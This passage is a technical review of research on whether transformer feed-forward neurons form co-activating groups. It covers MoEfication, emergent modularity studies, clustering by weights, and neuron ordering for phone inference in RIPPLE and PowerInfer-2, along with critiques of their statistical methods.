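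A partition can reflect real correlations even if the neurons don't form separate modules. For example, suppose 4,096 neurons are arranged in a circle and each token activates 100 neighbouring neurons somewhere on the circle. If each group contains 32 neighbours, a token's active neurons fall into four or five groups, compared with about 70 if neurons are assigned randomly to groups of the same size. But moving every boundary by 16 neurons would work just as well, because the circle has no natural divisions. A researcher could check for natural divisions by partitioning the neurons separately on each half of the data and seeing whether the same groups appear.

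### Whether the groups specialise by function

Several of the same researchers later asked whether MoEfication's groups have distinct functions. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested neurons on 576 narrow distinctions. Of these, 529 were between two senses of a word, 39 between true and altered facts, and eight between the answers to a standard language task. They scored each neuron by how well its highest activation in a text separated the two classes in a distinction.

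For each distinction, they took the top 1% of neurons in a layer and counted how many fell into each of 16 groups. They then added up each group's counts over all distinctions of one type, and called the group functional if chance would produce a total that high less than one time in 1,000. The table gives the share of groups in T5 that were functional.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
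|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

If the test were accurate, only about 0.1% of random groups would pass, but for word senses a quarter of them did. The test treats the distinctions as independent, although the same neuron can be among the best for many of them. A neuron that is among the best for 100 distinctions adds 100 entries to whichever group it belongs to. The comparison with random groups in the trained model is therefore much more reliable than the p-values. It shows a modest effect for word senses and a large one for tasks.

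Functional groups for tasks contained 3.3 times as many top neurons as an even spread would give, compared with 0.2 times for random groups. But the 0.2 figure includes a zero for every layer without a functional group. Only about one layer in nine would have had one, so the figure in those layers was around 2, and the real contrast is closer to 3.3 against 2.

Activation rates could also explain some of the specialisation. A neuron that is inactive on nearly every text can't separate two classes well, so the top neurons are probably active fairly often, and MoEfication tends to group frequently active neurons together. Comparing its groups with random ones doesn't control for this, but comparing them with groups of neurons that have similar activation rates would.

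#### Disrupting the groups

In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to selected groups of neurons in T5's last four layers. They divided each layer into 96 groups and ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four datasets. Disrupting the top 10% of groups in those layers, or about 3% of the groups in the whole model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to around the level of guessing. When the share disrupted was above about 6%, disrupting groups did more damage than disrupting the same number of individually top-ranked neurons.

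Zhang and colleagues take the extra damage as evidence that neurons in a group cooperate. However, the groups may have contained neurons with larger output weights, which pass on more of the noise. Disrupting low-ranked groups of the same size would be a useful control. The damage also extended to five datasets not used in the ranking, which suggests that the groups serve many tasks rather than forming a separate module for each.

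The study included Switch Transformer, whose designers built experts into it before training. The study classed 21.9% of these experts as functional for tasks, compared with 0.3% of random groups of the model's neurons. When restricted to functional experts and then fine-tuned, the model averaged 74.5% on seven tasks, compared with 72.8% with an equal number of other experts and 73.2% with no restriction. The model could therefore do almost as well without the experts supposedly specialised for a task.

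#### When the groups appear in training

To find out when this structure forms, Zhang and colleagues trained T5-Base for 200,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5,000. They divided the final model's neurons into groups and applied the same groups to every earlier checkpoint. The share of functional groups rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed fairly level. Using the final groups makes early structure harder to find, so the rise is good evidence that part of the final organisation was already present early in training.

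Zhang and colleagues also ranked groups and individual neurons by how well they made each distinction, and compared the rankings across successive saved versions of the model. The correlation for groups reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the rankings of individual neurons took until about 75% to stabilise. They conclude that the model first forms modules and then refines the neurons within them.

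An average over many neurons is steadier than a single neuron, so groups could settle before individual neurons without any such process. The researchers partly address this by testing random groups, which settled more slowly than MoEfication's. But the averages of random groups are close together, so small changes can easily reorder them. Any lasting difference between MoEfication's groups, such as how often their neurons fire, would make their order steadier.

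### Clustering neurons by their input weights

The near-tie in MoEfication suggests that a model's weights contain much of the information needed to group its neurons. If two neurons have similar input weights, their pre-activations can't differ by much:

$$|k_i\cdot x-k_j\cdot x|\le \|k_i-k_j\|\,\|x\|.$$

Neurons with quite different weights can respond to the same tokens, so clustering by weights finds only some of the neurons that fire together.

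Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) used this approach to improve fine-tuning in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*. They divided a layer into 64 clusters of neurons with similar input weights. For each token, they chose the clusters whose average input weights had the largest dot product with the token's vector. This dot product equals the cluster's average pre-activation, so the method works only if the neurons in a cluster respond alike. A cluster with one pre-activation of 10 and 31 of −1 has an average of −0.66 and would rank below a cluster where every value is 0.1.

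They used the clusters in one or two of the later layers and fine-tuned only small additions to the attention layers. BERT-Large's average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.35 with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.09 with the clusters. Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 46.96 to 47.58. In a related test with random groups instead of clusters, BERT-Large scored 0.11 points below ordinary fine-tuning, so switching off part of the layer wasn't enough by itself to raise the score.

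The gains are small, and they came from training with the clusters, not from running the model with them. When Qiu and colleagues restored the ordinary layer after fine-tuning, the model kept almost all of the improvement. They suggest that the clusters protect the model from neurons that interfere with learning the task.

The clusters don't separate active from inactive neurons very sharply. In BERT-Large, the selected clusters, apparently a quarter of the total, contained about 43% of the active neurons. Qiu and colleagues also found that different tasks used different clusters, but nearly all tasks used some of the same ones.

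### Setting the most active neurons apart

If the most active neurons are spread across many groups, a system has to run most of the groups for every token. Pei and colleagues avoid this by setting those neurons aside before grouping the rest. In their main configuration for Llama 2 7B, they divide each layer's 11,008 neurons into eight experts. Three shared experts contain the neurons with the highest activation rates and run on every token. A router then chooses three of the other five, so each token uses 75% of the layer's neurons.

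The shared experts hold 4,128 neurons, far more than the small group that is active on nearly every token. The neurons chosen for them are fairly stable across subjects. Selections for mathematics, science and computer code overlap by 80% to 86%, compared with about 38% for random selections of the same size.

To group the remaining neurons, Pei and colleagues record which ten neurons have the largest activations on each of 16,384 tokens. They then cluster neurons with similar records, measuring the difference between two records as the number of tokens on which one neuron is active and the other isn't:

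$$d_{ij}=T\,(r_i+r_j-2r_{ij}).$$

Removing the most active neurons reduces the influence of activation rates on this measure but doesn't eliminate it. Two neurons that are each active on 15 tokens, 10 of them shared, differ on 15 + 15 − 20 = 10 tokens. Two neurons that are each active on five tokens and never fire together also differ on 10 tokens. Both pairs therefore count as equally similar, even though the first has a lift of over 700 and the second a lift of zero. The average neuron is active on only about 15 tokens in the sample, so many neurons may end up in the same cluster mainly because they are rarely active.

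The method still did much better than earlier methods in Pei and colleagues' comparison, where every model used 75% of its neurons and received the same brief fine-tuning. G-MoEfication is a version of MoEfication for models without exact zeros, and Read-ME groups neurons by subject area.

| Method | MMLU with its own router | MMLU with Pei and colleagues' router |
|---|---|---|
| MoEfication, weight-based | 35.2% | 37.3% |
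| G-MoEfication | 36.4% | 39.2% |
| Read-ME | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Pei and colleagues | – | 44.0% |

Their router accounts for two to six points of the improvement. The remaining five to seven come from the shared experts and the activation-based clusters. The comparison doesn't separate these two changes, so the advantage could come mostly from always keeping the neurons that fire most often. Testing a version with the same shared experts and a random partition of the rest would show how much the clustering adds.

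The results also suggest that the neurons that matter for a token are spread over many groups. With 25% of neurons switched off, Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.9% to 63.4%. In a version with 16 experts, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.27 to 5.78 with 25% switched off, and to 7.71 with 50%. By contrast, in the idealised test of Prox, which chooses neurons one at a time, most models' perplexity rose by less than 3% with 70% switched off. The models differ, and part of the gap comes from the router's mistakes, but switching off whole groups does much more harm than switching off individually chosen neurons.

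### Storing neurons together on a phone

Grouping can be useful even if the model never switches off a whole group. Phones often have too little working memory for a large model, so they must read some neurons from flash storage as needed. Flash storage is much faster with a few large reads than with many small ones. *PowerInfer-2* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports speeds of 450 megabytes per second with 4-kilobyte blocks and 4 gigabytes per second with 512-kilobyte blocks. If two neurons that fire together are stored next to each other, the phone can load both in one read.

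Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLE*, used this idea to reorder the neurons in storage. They counted how often each pair fired together over 1,000 sentences, then repeatedly joined the pairs with the highest counts until all the neurons formed a single line. They define the co-activation probability of a pair as

$$P(ij)=\frac{f_{ij}}{\sum_{k,l} f_{kl}},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the number of times both neurons were active. This is the pair's share of all co-activations in the layer, not the chance that one neuron is active when the other is. In a layer of 16,384 neurons, the average value is about four in a billion.

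Dividing every count by the same total doesn't correct for activation rate, so pairs of frequently active neurons rank highest whether or not their activity is correlated. This is reasonable for storage, because the phone saves a read whenever two neurons stored next to each other are both active. But the speed-up doesn't measure how correlated the neurons are.

In an OPT model, the average read grew from 1.05 neurons to about 3.3 after reordering, and in a ReLU version of Llama 2 from 1.10 to about 2.9. Sorting independent neurons by activation rate would also lengthen the reads, to an average of roughly

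$$\frac{1}{1-\tilde r},\qquad \tilde r=\frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the average activation rate with each neuron weighted by its own rate. To reach 3.3 neurons per read this way, $\tilde r$ would have to be about 70%. That would require a few very active neurons to produce most of the layer's activity, so real associations probably contributed. Storing the neurons in order of their rates would show how much.

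Wang and colleagues cut loading time by a factor of up to 3.23 compared with an earlier system, LLM in a Flash. The new neuron order alone made loading 1.30 times as fast on average across five models. Most of the remaining gain came from reading through small gaps between active neurons and from changing what the phone keeps in memory. The total gain was much smaller in the denser models, at 14% for Llama 2 7B and 10% for Mistral 7B. An order based on one dataset also worked on others, as we would expect if either the associations between neurons or their activation rates are stable across datasets.

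#### Frequency or co-activation

The papers on the two phone systems differ on how regular neuron activity is. Wang and colleagues describe each neuron as consistently active with a stable group of others. Xue and colleagues describe activity on a single token as dispersed and irregular, and build their clusters mainly on how often neurons fire. Their system runs large clusters of hot neurons on the phone's neural processor, which handles dense computation well, and small clusters of cold neurons on its main processor.

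The set of neurons that PowerInfer-2 treats as hot depends on how many tokens the phone processes at once. In one layer of Bamboo-7B, the share of highly active neurons rose from less than 1% with one token to about 75% with 32. The share would also rise steeply if each neuron fired independently from token to token, because a neuron with a 3% activation rate would then have a 62% chance of being active on at least one of 32 tokens.

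PowerInfer-2 generated text 3.84 times as fast as LLM in a Flash on average, but this doesn't show which view is right. The figure covers the whole process of generating text, while RIPPLE's figures cover only loading. PowerInfer-2 also gains speed by using both processors and by computing while it loads.

The systems' different approaches make more sense once the hot neurons are already in memory. The phone then loads only cold neurons, which may fire together too rarely to be worth bundling (always loading as a unit). But a low co-activation percentage wouldn't show that the neurons fire independently. Suppose co-activation is 20% among neurons that are each active on 3% of tokens. If the 20% is the chance that one neuron is active when the other is, the lift is 20/3, or almost 7. If it is Jaccard similarity, the lift is about 11. It can't be the share of all tokens on which both neurons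 are active, because each is active on only 3%.

If the 20% is the chance that one neuron is active when the other is, an engineer could still reasonably decide against bundling. Reading the two neurons separately would take 600 reads over 10,000 tokens. Storing them side by side and loading only the active ones would cut this to 540, compared with 591 if they fired independently. Bundling would also take 540 reads, but the phone would load 1,080 neurons instead of 600, and nearly half would be inactive. Whether bundling is worthwhile depends on whether the number of reads or the amount of data limits the phone's speed.
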